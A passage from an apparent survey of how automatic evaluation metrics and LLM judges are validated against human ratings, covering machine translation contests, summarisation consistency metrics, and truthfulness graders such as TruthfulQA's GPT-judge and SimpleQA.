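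To find such systems, Mathur and colleagues measured how far each system's human score lies from the median. They divided this distance by 1.483 times the median distance of all the systems and removed any system for which the result exceeded 2.5. Medians are useful here because a bad system hardly moves them, whereas it would inflate a standard deviation and so help to hide itself. In the table, system F scores 14 and none of the others exceeds 1.2. Applied to the 2019 contest, the rule changed some correlations drastically:

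| Metric and language pair | All systems | Without outliers |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, English–German | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-1, English–German | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| YiSi-2, English–German | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU, English–Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU, Gujarati–English | 0.83 | 0.97 |

YiSi-1 compares the meaning of phrases in the output and the reference, using a language model's internal representations. YiSi-2 does the same with the source sentence in place of the reference. On English–German, YiSi-2's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with human judgements across all systems, but no correlation among 20 of them.

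The Gujarati row shows why researchers should examine outliers before discarding them. Most metrics scored a bad system too high there, so removing that system also removed evidence against the metrics. Similarly, dropping the edited entry from the NIST evaluation raised R² to 0.87 but hid BLEU's worst failure. A researcher who validates a sycophancy judge on ten models, one of them known to be highly sycophantic, should report the correlation with and without that model and look at the plot.

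Mathur and colleagues also examined the decisions that researchers base on metrics, using 1,362 pairs of systems. Papers typically claimed progress based on a gain of one or two BLEU points (on a scale of 0 to 100), but human judgements confirmed an improvement only about half the time for gains of that size. When the difference was 3 to 5 points, people still saw no significant difference in about a quarter of the pairs. Where BLEU showed no significant difference, people preferred one of the systems in half the cases. Newer metrics made fewer errors. But more than half of the wrong decisions made by each of the five metrics tested were also made by the other four, so agreement among several metrics is weak evidence that they are right.

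### When professional translators replaced the raters

All of these checks took the contest's human ratings as correct. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, collected new ratings for the 2020 contest from professional translators, who could see the source text and the whole document. The translators did not give overall scores. They used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which a rater marks each error in the text and gives it a category and a severity. A formula then adds up the penalties:

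| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Passage too garbled to mark up | 25 |

Freitag and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between stable rankings and clear differences between systems. Three of six translators rated each segment in ten sets of translations for each of two language pairs. Some sets were human translations, included without a label.

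The professionals' rankings were weakly correlated with the original rankings for English–German and negatively correlated for Chinese–English. For Chinese–English, the original ratings had put a human translation last of nine, while the professionals put it second of ten, behind only another human translation. A system that had come second fell to ninth. For English–German, a human translation that deliberately paraphrased as freely as possible rose from tenth to third, above every machine translation.

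Several things had changed at once, so the reversal does not have a single cause. The original Chinese–English raters were crowd workers who compared the output with a reference without consulting the Chinese, while the English–German raters were researchers and translators. The contest had also collected fewer than one usable rating per segment. Another experiment suggests that raters' expertise mattered more than having them mark errors. When a separate group of professionals simply rated each segment from 0 to 6, their ranking of systems mostly matched the MQM ranking. Crowd workers using the same scale ranked the systems differently, and for Chinese–English they put a machine first and one of the human translations seventh.

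Using the professional ratings as the reference completely changed the order of the metrics, according to Freitag and colleagues, and made most of them look better. The average Kendall correlation between a metric's ranking of systems and the human ranking rose from 0.44 to 0.64 for English–German and from 0.31 to 0.44 for Chinese–English. Almost every metric matched the professional ratings more closely than the original human ratings did. Errors in those original ratings therefore explained part of the metrics' apparent disagreement with people.

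But the professional ratings also exposed a failure in the metrics. When the human translations were added to the systems being ranked, the metrics' average correlation with MQM fell to 0.12 for English–German and 0.16 for Chinese–English, because the metrics did not score the human translations as better. The original raters had largely missed the difference too, so their ratings could not reveal the failure.

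MQM improved the human reference, but its ratings are still uncertain. Some translators gave scores 20 to 30% above or below the average. Tan and Monz (2025), in the paper introducing the metric *ReMedy*, cite Kendall correlations of only about 0.2 to 0.45 between MQM raters. Averaging over many segments removes much of this noise. Freitag and colleagues estimated that it would take about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,700 for Chinese–English to produce a ranking close to the one from their full set of ratings (a Kendall correlation of 0.9). They also estimated that ratings are more informative when spread over many documents.

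### Scoring decisions between systems

The contest also changed how it measures agreement. In 2021 Kocmi and colleagues proposed replacing correlation with pairwise accuracy, which is better suited to what researchers usually want to know, whether the new system is better than the old one. Pairwise accuracy is also harder to inflate. For the six invented systems in the table, it is only 67%, while the correlation is 0.97. WMT used pairwise accuracy for system rankings in 2022 and 2023.

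Pairwise accuracy treats every pair alike, including those where the human ratings barely favour one system. Thompson and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with soft pairwise accuracy, which WMT adopted the same year. For each pair, a permutation test estimates how confident the human ratings allow us to be that one system is better, and a second test does the same for the metric's scores. The agreement on the pair is

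1 − |human confidence − metric confidence|

and the final score is the average over all pairs. Suppose the human ratings support a confidence of 0.55 that system A is better than B, and the metric's scores support 0.45. Pairwise accuracy records a complete failure, but the soft version gives 0.90, since both sources show practically no difference. If the two confidences are 0.98 and 0.52, pairwise accuracy records a success and the soft version only 0.54. This protects metrics from penalties for coin-flip pairs, and it stops them from earning full credit for lucky guesses.

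The gap between system-level and item-level agreement can be large. In results from the 2022 contest that Tan and Monz collected, Google's language model PaLM, only prompted for a score, put 90.1% of system pairs in the right order, compared with 85.0% for MetricX-XXL, a much smaller model trained on human ratings. On pairs of translations of the same sentence, MetricX-XXL did better, with 58.8% to PaLM's 50.8%.

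### Ties, and metrics that never read the source

Tied human scores complicate the validation of metrics on single sentences, but hardly affect validation on whole systems. Raters often give two translations the same score, for example because neither contains an error, but a metric that outputs decimals almost never does. If ties count as disagreements, the metric loses credit for every pair that people scored equally. In 2023, Deutsch and colleagues proposed counting a pair as correct if both the human scores and the metric scores are tied, and treating metric scores that are close together as ties. WMT adopted this tie-calibrated accuracy for single segments.

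*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (DiIanni and Deutsch, 2025) tested tie-calibrated accuracy with "sentinel" metrics, which other researchers had designed to lack the information needed to judge a translation. One sentinel receives the translation but neither the source nor a reference, so it can detect awkward writing but cannot check the meaning. On the 2024 English–German data, it ranked sixth of 26 metrics, ahead of established metrics that do compare the translation with its source. Another sentinel receives only the source, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. People had rated 42.9% of the pairs as ties, so its accuracy was 0.429, almost the same as BLEU's 0.431.

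Pooling all the scores and computing one Pearson correlation causes a different error. The sentinel that receives only the source then ranks 13th, well above BLEU at 22nd, because some sentences are harder to translate and a metric can predict low scores for them without looking at any translation. Graders of factual answers could score well in the same way if questions on obscure topics attract more false answers. Sentinels are easy to build for other tasks. A truthfulness judge that receives only the question, or only the answer's style, shows how much agreement with human judgement is possible without checking any facts.

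DiIanni and Deutsch propose an alternative called pairwise difference Pearson. For every pair of translations of the same sentence, the researcher calculates the difference between the two human scores and the difference between the two metric scores, then pools these differences over all sentences and computes a single Pearson correlation. Differences in difficulty between sentences cancel out, and a pair that differs by one minor error counts for much less than a pair that differs by a serious mistranslation. By this measure, the sentinel that never receives the source falls to 16th place, and the one that receives only the source scores zero.

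They offer a second argument for the new measure. WMT had collected additional rounds of human MQM ratings for 2023, which can be ranked as if they were metrics. For English–German, the pairwise difference correlation ranks these human ratings first and second, while tie-calibrated accuracy ranks them fifth and eighth. That supports the new measure only if people are better raters than the best metrics. As the section on agreement explained, a good metric can match one rater more closely than a second rater does, so choosing a measure because it ranks people highest partly assumes that they are better. The sentinel results are stronger evidence, because nobody can judge whether a translation preserves the meaning of its source without seeing that source. Like Pearson correlation, the new measure can also be distorted by one extreme score.

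### Which kind of quality the contest rewards

Even with good raters and a sound statistic, the choice of systems affects which metric ranks highest. A translation can be adequate (convey the content of the source) without being fluent, and vice versa. MQM categories let researchers score the two separately. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) did this for five WMT data sets in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* and found that in 26 to 33% of system pairs, the system with the better adequacy score had the worse fluency score, so no metric can agree with both scores on those pairs.

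The contest's official ranking uses the total MQM penalty, so the component that varies more across systems has more influence on the ranking. Suppose three systems have adequacy penalties of 1, 3 and 5 and fluency penalties of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. The total ranks them in order of adequacy, even though fluency alone would reverse the order. In the real data, adequacy varied about three times as much as fluency, and the total agreed with adequacy on 96% of pairs and with fluency on 76%. This gives an advantage to metrics that track adequacy.

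Part of this advantage is deliberate, since translators consider errors of meaning more serious. The rest depends on which systems happened to take part. To isolate this second part, Shayegh and colleagues divided the variation between systems by the variation within each system's own output. Any extra weight the scheme gives to an error type multiplies both and cancels out. The ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency, so the participating systems did differ more in adequacy. When they assembled artificial systems that differed mainly in fluency, the total agreed with fluency on 82% of pairs and with adequacy on only 62%. They proposed adding such systems to balance the contest.

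Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, reject that remedy, although Shayegh was an author of both papers. They argue that the artificial systems do not resemble real ones, and that nobody can call a sample of systems biased without knowing what a representative sample would be. Their method keeps the real systems and gives them different weights to reach a chosen balance,

β = adequacy variance / (adequacy variance + fluency variance)

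where the variances are between systems. Many sets of weights can produce the same β, so their algorithm selects the one closest to equal weights. The variances in the earlier paper imply a natural β of about 0.88 for Chinese–English in 2023 but 0.69 for English–German in 2024. The contest therefore rewarded somewhat different things in those two cases without anyone having decided that it should. Setting β makes the decision explicit but cannot say which value is right. For a medical leaflet one might well want it close to 1.

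The same effect can occur with truthfulness scores that combine several properties. If the models in a validation differ mainly in how often they decline to answer, a judge that reliably detects refusals may rank them accurately even if it is bad at recognising false statements.

### Two human references at once

By 2025 the WMT contest used MQM for only some language pairs. For others it used a cheaper scheme called error span annotation, in which expert raters mark the errors and their severity and also give an overall score from 0 to 100. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe Google's entry in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*. Their metric is a language model trained on past WMT ratings. To handle both schemes, they added a label to its input stating which kind of human score it should predict.

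Their preparatory experiments on the 2024 data show how closely a metric fits the ratings it was trained on. On single English–German segments rated with MQM, a version trained only on MQM scores reached a tie-calibrated accuracy of 54.7%, and one trained only on the older slider ratings reached 50.4%. On the language pairs with error span annotation, the version trained on slider ratings scored slightly higher, at 54.7% against 54.2%. A version trained on both kinds of rating, with the label, did about as well as the better version in each case. These were single training runs, so the half-point difference may be noise. The final metric judged single segments better than its predecessor in all three MQM language pairs, but it ranked whole systems better in only one of them and worse in the other two.

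## Summarisation: from word overlap to factual consistency

Summarisation researchers also began by counting shared words. Their problem is harder in one respect than that of translators, because two good summaries of an article can differ in content as well as wording. ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, compares a summary with one or more reference summaries written by people. BLEU starts from the words of the output, but ROUGE originally measured how much of the reference the output recovers:

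ROUGE-n = runs of n words shared with the reference / runs of n words in the reference

ROUGE-1 counts the single words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Many later papers report an F1 score, which also penalises a summary for words that are not in the reference.

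Lin validated ROUGE on the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), yearly contests run by NIST, by comparing it with human ratings of how much of the reference's content each summary covered. He found that extra references raised the correlation, but that one was enough for the metric to be useful. Like BLEU, however, ROUGE can score a false sentence above a correct paraphrase, as in this invented case:

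- Reference: "the court ruled that the company must pay the workers for overtime"
- Summary: "the court ruled that the workers must pay the company for overtime"

The summary says the wrong side must pay, but it uses exactly the same words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 is 1.00. It shares 9 of 11 adjacent word pairs, so its ROUGE-2 is 0.82. A correct paraphrase, "the company owes its workers for extra hours, judges found", has F1 scores of only 0.36 for ROUGE-1 and 0.20 for ROUGE-2.

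### Four kinds of quality and two kinds of rater

Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, separated factual accuracy from other kinds of quality. They collected summaries of 100 news articles from 16 models and had people rate each summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions:

- coherence: whether the sentences form a well-organised whole
- consistency: whether the source article supports every statement
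- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well written
- relevance: whether the summary selects the important content

Five crowd workers and three experts who had written research on summarisation gave every summary four ratings, including one for consistency and one for fluency. The two groups' average scores were almost uncorrelated. In one summary, about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, a model wrote that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The experts gave it 2.0 for consistency and the crowd workers gave it 3.4. Another summary was accurate but repeated itself. The experts gave it 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency, while the crowd workers gave it 2.8 and 3.2. The crowd workers seem to have formed one general impression of each summary and used it for all four ratings.

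The experts did not agree well at first either. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41, below the crowd workers' 0.49. It rose to 0.71 after a second round, but in that round they rechecked their largest disagreements and could see each other's scores, so the higher figure does not measure independent agreement. *SummEval*'s scheme has also been hard to reuse. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, tried all four dimensions, found agreement of about zero, and kept only coherence and consistency.

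Fabbri and colleagues used the expert ratings to test the metrics. These are some of the Kendall correlations between the metrics' rankings of the models and the experts' rankings:

| | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-3 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore (F1) | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
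| Summary length | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Length of copied passages | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

BERTScore matches words by meaning, using a language model's internal representations. Surprisingly, ROUGE-3 did best on consistency, although it doesn't use the source article. The last row suggests an explanation. Most of the models copied heavily, and a copied sentence rarely contradicts its source. The average length of the copied passages predicted consistency better than all but two of the metrics, although it checks no facts. Like the sentinel metrics in translation, it shows how closely a metric can agree with human judgement by using a shortcut. This shortcut would fail on models that paraphrase.

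The models' average consistency ratings were also close together. Most were above 4.6 out of 5, so many of the pairs that Kendall's τ counts differed by a few hundredths of a point. The human-written references averaged 4.47, lower than most models, because many contained links and teasers for other articles. A metric that scores summaries by their similarity to these references therefore rewards some of the same faults.

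### Conclusions that changed with the systems

Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, checked whether older findings about metrics, mostly from TAC (the contest that succeeded DUC), still held on summaries from 25 newer systems. Of these systems, 11 were extractive (they select sentences from the article) and 14 abstractive (they write new ones). The researchers split each reference summary into about ten short facts, and crowd workers marked which of these they could infer from each system's summary.

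On the TAC data, the best metrics were MoverScore, which compares meanings, and JS-2, which compares how often word pairs occur. On the newer systems, ROUGE-2 significantly outperformed every other metric for abstractive systems and for abstractive and extractive systems combined. MoverScore's correlation with human scores was only 0.05 across the extractive systems, but 0.74 when comparing different summaries of the same article. A researcher who knew only the second figure might have wrongly trusted MoverScore to rank systems.

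This human reference measures only coverage. A summary that contains all ten facts gets full marks even if it adds three false ones, so ROUGE-2's good result doesn't show whether the metric detects errors.

These rankings of metrics rest on correlations estimated from a limited set of articles and systems. In *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) examined three ways to bootstrap such a correlation: resampling the articles, the systems, or both. They split the systems and articles in half, computed a 95% interval from one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation found in the other. For system rankings on the *SummEval* data, it did so 70% of the time when they resampled only articles, 81% when they resampled only systems, and 98% when they resampled both. Judging how well a metric will work on new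 models therefore requires treating the tested models as a sample too.

The resulting intervals were wide. Only BERTScore and QAEval, a question-answering metric, significantly outperformed ROUGE, and only in some settings. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), a follow-up by the same researchers, gives the interval for ROUGE-2 on *SummEval* as −0.09 to 0.84, so the metric could be useless or very good. Running each metric on all 11,490 test articles, instead of only the 100 that people had rated, costs almost nothing and narrowed the intervals by an average of 51% on *SummEval* and 16% on Bhandari and colleagues' data. The remaining uncertainty comes largely from the human ratings, which are still expensive to collect.

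They also found that published papers reported an average improvement of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points (out of 100) on this news data. Among pairs of systems that differed by less than that, their best estimate of the correlation between ROUGE-1 and human judgement was near zero, so a typical reported improvement was little or no evidence that human raters would judge the new system better.

### Unfaithful summaries

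None of this work was designed mainly to find false statements. By 2020 false statements had become a pressing problem. Fabbri and colleagues cite earlier research that found invented facts in up to 30% of generated summaries. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) found far more in one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. Its raters marked passages that the article did not support and distinguished two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents something in the article, for example by saying that the workers must pay the company when the company must pay them. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the article does not mention, such as the year the company was founded.

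More than 70% of the generated summaries contained at least one hallucination. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of those were also false. Most of the human-written references contained unsupported material too, because the "summary" in this data set is the article's opening sentence, which often gives details that the rest of the article leaves out. Models trained on these sentences learn to add details that aren't in the text they are summarising.

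ROUGE and BERTScore correlated only weakly with the raters' judgements of faithfulness, with Spearman coefficients of 0.2 or less. A model trained to recognise entailment reached 0.43, which is still modest. The entailment model compared the summary with the article instead of with another summary, an advantage that tuning could not give ROUGE.

### Metrics that read the source

Entailment means that one text, if true, makes another true. An entailment model receives two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first supports the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Because such models usually learned from short texts, a common method compares single sentences. For each summary sentence h, it finds the source sentence s that supports it best, and then averages over the summary:

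consistency = average over h of [ max over s of P(s entails h) ]

Taking the maximum makes sense because one supporting sentence is enough. But the method can reject a true statement that combines facts from two source sentences, neither of which supports it alone.

In question-answering metrics, software picks a phrase in the summary, such as "the workers", and generates a question that the phrase answers, such as "Who must pay for overtime?". A second model answers the question from the source. If it answers "the company", the mismatch lowers the score. The method can show a user where the error is, but a badly worded question or a wrong answer from the second model also looks like an error in the summary.

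Question-answering metrics measure different things depending on which text the questions come from. QAEval generates its questions from the reference summary and answers them from the summary under test, so it measures coverage. An invented fact doesn't lower the score, because none of the questions are about it. To check consistency, a metric must generate questions from the summary under test and answer them from the source.

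### FRANK: error types and partial correlation

Once several consistency metrics existed, researchers needed human labels that could tell them apart. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had people label errors in 2,250 summaries by nine models. They defined seven types, shown here with invented examples for an article which reports that a court ruled on Monday that a company must pay its workers for overtime:

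| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong relation | The court denied that the company must pay |
| Wrong entity | The union must pay |
| Wrong circumstance | The court ruled on Friday |
| Unclear or wrong reference | The company met the workers. They must pay |
| Wrong link between statements | The company must pay because it appealed |
| Not in the article | The company, founded in 1990, must pay |
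| Grammar that obscures the meaning | The company must the overtime ruled |

Unlike a single average score, labels like these show which kinds of error a metric misses. A metric that flags unfamiliar names might catch the union and the founding date but miss the wrong weekday.

FRANK also corrects for a confounder, which is the model that wrote each summary. Suppose 90% of model A's summaries and 30% of model B's are consistent, and a metric gives every summary by A 0.8 and every summary by B 0.4. The scores depend only on which model wrote the summary, perhaps through its style, but over equal numbers of summaries from each model their correlation with the human labels is still 0.61.

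A partial correlation removes this effect by holding the model constant. The researcher subtracts each model's average from its metric scores and from its human scores, then correlates the remainders. In the example, this leaves nothing to correlate, because all of A's summaries have the same metric score and so do all of B's. When Pagnoni and colleagues controlled for the model in this way, the correlations of all the metrics they tested were low. The adjustment suits a metric meant to find errors in single summaries. It is wrong for testing whether a metric ranks models correctly, because it removes the differences between models that the ranking depends on.

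### TRUE: from correlation to classification

Even a partial correlation does not show how often the metric will separate a sound summary from a faulty one. To address this, *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) brings together 11 data sets from summarisation, dialogue, paraphrasing and fact verification. Because the data sets used different rating scales, *TRUE* converts every human rating to a yes/no label for whether the source text supports everything in the output.

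They then measured how well each metric separated the two classes using the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen consistent text scores higher than a randomly chosen inconsistent one. Random scores give an expected AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three consistent texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two inconsistent ones score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the 6 pairs of one consistent and one inconsistent text, the metric orders 5 correctly, so its AUC is 0.83.

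Unlike kappa, the AUC does not depend on how common errors are, which makes results from different data sets easier to compare. But it does not provide a cut-off, so anyone who wants to flag individual summaries still has to choose one using labelled data. With a cut-off of 0.5, the metric in the example mislabels two of the five texts.

In *TRUE*, large entailment models and question-answering metrics performed best. They also made partly different mistakes, so combining them helped.

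### LLM judges and a familiar outlier problem

LLM judges have since come into use alongside these metrics. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 metrics on texts in six Indian languages. Two native speakers per language rated the summaries for faithfulness, focus, coverage and coherence. LLM judges agreed most closely with the human ratings, and one of them, DeepSeek-V3, had the highest correlations on individual summaries.

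The faithfulness results, however, should be read with some caution. Kulkarni and colleagues looked for outliers in the human ratings, using the median-based rule from machine translation with a stricter threshold. Nearly all the faithfulness outliers were in Bengali and Gujarati, and removing them lowered most metrics' correlations with faithfulness. Raters also agreed most on faithfulness in those two languages (Pearson correlations of 0.80 and 0.85), so extreme summaries may have inflated human agreement as well.

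The ratings for faithfulness, focus and coverage were also strongly correlated with each other. A judge that assessed only whether a summary covered the main points could therefore appear good at detecting false statements. To rule this out, a researcher needs summaries that do well on coverage but badly on faithfulness, or the reverse, such as a complete summary with one reversed fact.

### Why the source makes the task easier

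Judging consistency is easier than judging truth in general because all the evidence is in the article. The rater can check every claim against it without knowing anything about the subject. Any claim the article does not support is inconsistent, whether the article contradicts it or never mentions it. If a fluent sentence misleads the rater, she can catch the mistake by rereading the article. The metric can take the same article as input, so its scores and her judgements address the same question.

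Even so, people find the task hard. In FRANK, raters' agreement on whether a sentence was factual reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.58. An error can be corrected when the evidence is at hand, but a hurried rater may still miss it.

Consistency is also a narrower property than truthfulness. If the article gives the wrong death toll, a consistent summary repeats it, and a summary that silently corrects it counts as unfaithful. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) shows that the choice of evidence can change how human and model summaries rank. Four automatic tools checked claims in the summaries against outside sources, and the human summaries scored higher on average. When the tools used only the source document, the human summaries fell below the average of the five models on one data set, SciNews, but they recovered when outside knowledge was allowed again. Because these scores are automatic,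 they cannot establish which summaries were more accurate.

A model's answer to an open question usually comes with no source document, so the rater has to decide where to look, which sources to believe and when to stop searching. A claim she cannot confirm may still be true.

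## Judging short answers: TruthfulQA and the graders that followed

One way to make up for a missing source document is to ask only questions that somebody has already researched. Lin and colleagues did this in 2021 for TruthfulQA, probably the first benchmark of model truthfulness with a full validation of its automatic grader. It has 817 questions in 38 categories. Most of the questions invite a popular misconception, such as the one about what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot. Each question comes with a source and sets of true and false reference answers.

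Refusals such as "I have no comment" count as truthful, so Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately.

### Who supplied the human labels

Lin and colleagues labelled all the answers themselves, without seeing which model or prompt had produced them. They gave each answer one of 13 descriptions, each with a preset score, such as "mostly true" (0.9) or "mixed true/false" (0.1), and counted scores of 0.5 or more as true. The cut-off has some odd effects. A bare "No" in reply to a "why" question has no truth value but scores 0.5 and so counts as true, while a self-contradictory answer scores 0.49 and counts as false.

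The people who labelled the answers had also written the questions and the reference answers. This probably made the labels consistent, but any mistake in the reference answers could carry over into the labels. As a check, one outsider chose the true answer from a pair for 100 questions and disagreed with the reference answers on 7. Another answered 250 questions with internet access, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of those answers false. They attributed some of these disagreements to haste and estimated that informed readers would dispute 2 to 6% of their evaluations. A difference of a few percentage points between two models' scores could therefore come from the labels.

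### How GPT-judge learned to grade

GPT-judge is a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that Lin and colleagues fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is true. Its training data included about 6,900 reference answers and about 15,500 model-written answers labelled by the researchers. The model-written answers correspond to all 817 questions for each of 19 combinations of model and prompt.

Lin and colleagues tested how GPT-judge would do on an unfamiliar model family by training it on three of the four families (GPT-3, GPT-Neo/J, GPT-2 and UnifiedQA) and testing it on the fourth, repeating this for each family. Every question was in the training data, so the test doesn't show how the judge would do on new questions. The researchers intended GPT-judge only for these 817 questions.

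They compared it with simpler metrics that use the reference answers directly:

truth score = similarity to the closest true reference − similarity to the closest false reference

A positive score means "true". TruthfulQA measured similarity in three ways, using ROUGE-1, BLEURT (a trained metric that compares meanings), and another copy of GPT-3 trained to predict whether two answers mean the same thing. The table gives the percentage of answers on which each method matched the human label. The first column shows the accuracy of giving every answer the more common label.

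| Answers from | One label for all | ROUGE-1 | BLEURT | GPT-3 similarity | GPT-judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default prompt | 79.6 (false) | 89.0 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 96.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 (true) | 91.9 | 94.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |
| GPT-3 175B, long-form prompt | 64.3 (false) | 66.6 | 67.6 | 70.7 | 79.8 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 53.9 (true) | 68.1 | 70.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 |
| Human participant | 94 (true) | 71.7 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 89.5 |

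GPT-judge beat the three similarity metrics on every set of answers. The UnifiedQA row is the best evidence for GPT-judge. UnifiedQA models write answers in a very different form from the GPT families, and the similarity metrics did badly on them. A judge trained without any UnifiedQA answers still graded 91% of them correctly. The similarity metrics did well on the "helpful" prompt, perhaps because the model was instructed to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain, and that phrase is easy to grade.

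The grader's 96.2% score on GPT-3 175B is high partly because most of the model's answers were false, so a grader that called everything false would have scored 79.6%. Kappa, which corrects for this, is roughly 0.88 for GPT-3 175B and 0.82 for UnifiedQA 2.8B, so the two results are closer than the raw percentages suggest. For long-form answers, kappa is only about 0.57.

On the human participant's answers, GPT-judge did worse than a grader that called everything true. Only 15 of the 250 answers were false, so that grader would have made 15 mistakes, while GPT-judge made about 26. Even if GPT-judge caught all 15 false answers, it must also have flagged about 26 true ones, so at most 37% of its "false" labels were right. This is the same false-alarm problem as in the invented grader example.

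Lin and colleagues found that GPT-judge did poorly on answers that were long, qualified or indirect. When asked whether there is gravity on the International Space Station, one participant explained that Earth's gravity acts on the station but that its motion leaves the astronauts weightless, and GPT-judge marked this answer false.

### Ranking models with GPT-judge

Errors on single answers partly cancel when a researcher only wants each model's percentage of true answers. For 14 of the 19 combinations of model and prompt, GPT-judge's percentage was within 2 points of the human one. These are some of the others, along with the two GPT-3 prompts from the previous table:

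| Answers from | Humans: % true | GPT-judge: % true | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default prompt | 20.4 | 20.6 | +0.2 |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" prompt | 58.1 | 57.2 | −0.9 |
| GPT-3 175B, long-form prompt | 35.7 | 40.5 | +4.8 |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0 | 63.2 | +5.2 |
| UnifiedQA 220M | 56.9 | 59.1 | +2.2 |
| UnifiedQA 2.8B | 54.0 | 56.2 | +2.2 |

The judge was wrong on about 20% of the answers in the long-form row. If both tables describe the same version of the judge, it accepted false answers in 12.5% of all cases and rejected true ones in 7.7%. These errors partly cancel, leaving a net error of 4.8 points.

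The 19 combinations form 171 pairs, and GPT-judge put 165 of them (96%) in the same order as the human labels. Three of the six reversals involve the long-form prompt. Two others put the smallest UnifiedQA models above GPT-3 with the "helpful" prompt, which people had ranked first. GPT-judge had a slight bias towards the UnifiedQA family, scoring all four models too high.

The models were easy to rank because their human scores were far apart, ranging from 12.5% to 58.1%. Lin and colleagues also don't specify whether the judge used for this ranking had trained on the same answers, which would also have made the ranking easier. However, they plotted scores from judges that had not trained on answers from the model family being scored, and these scores preserved the order of model sizes within each family.

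### Retired judges and a multiple-choice shortcut

GPT-judge is no longer available because it ran on Curie, a model that OpenAI had withdrawn by February 2024. *truthfulqa info judge llama2 7B*, from the American research institute Ai2, describes replacement judges for truthfulness and informativeness built on the open model Llama 2. An open model solves the access problem, but the accuracy figures above are for GPT-judge, so researchers have to check a replacement against human labels before comparing its scores with older ones.

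Many researchers avoid judges by using TruthfulQA's multiple-choice form. In the original version, the score is the share of the model's probability that goes to the true reference answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the multiple-choice form without seeing the questions, because the options alone can reveal the answer. If three options say that Walt Disney's body is frozen or hidden in a theme park and the fourth says that it was cremated, the fourth is probably true. The decision tree serves the same purpose as the sentinel metrics in machine translation.

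In response, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) introduced a version with one true and one false option, matched in format and length where possible. The new version still contains some clues to which option is true. *Judging by the Cover* describes an audit that tests whether the true option can be picked from surface features alone. The paper's method had to discard 314 of the 790 pairs to bring the audit's performance close to chance (an AUC of 0.528).

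All three ways of scoring remain in use. In *Truth Knows No Language*, Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues translated TruthfulQA into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish and compared 12 open models using human evaluation, multiple choice and LLM judges. But the benchmark no longer separates the strongest models well. Evans and colleagues thought Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already close to a human baseline on the two-option version.

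### SimpleQA and its three grades

Newer graders have a simpler task because they check answers to questions about a single fact. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions selected to be hard for GPT-4, each meant to have one indisputable answer. An LLM judge compares the model's answer with the reference and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. The original judge was a prompted ChatGPT model, according to *HalluLens* (2025).

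Accuracy over all questions rewards knowledge, and accuracy over attempted questions rewards caution. SimpleQA combines them in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

F1 = 2 × correct answers / (all questions + attempted questions)

This formula still encourages guessing. One more attempt raises the score, on average, whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 0.28 can therefore raise its expected score with guesses that are wrong 85% of the time.

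*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) reduced the set to 1,000 cleaner questions, and its results show how much the treatment of refusals matters. The last column of the table counts refusals as truthful, as TruthfulQA does.

| Model | Attempted | Correct | Wrong | F1 | Not wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9% | 55.3% | 43.6% | 55.6 | 56.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.3% | 39.8% | 59.5% | 39.9 | 40.5% |
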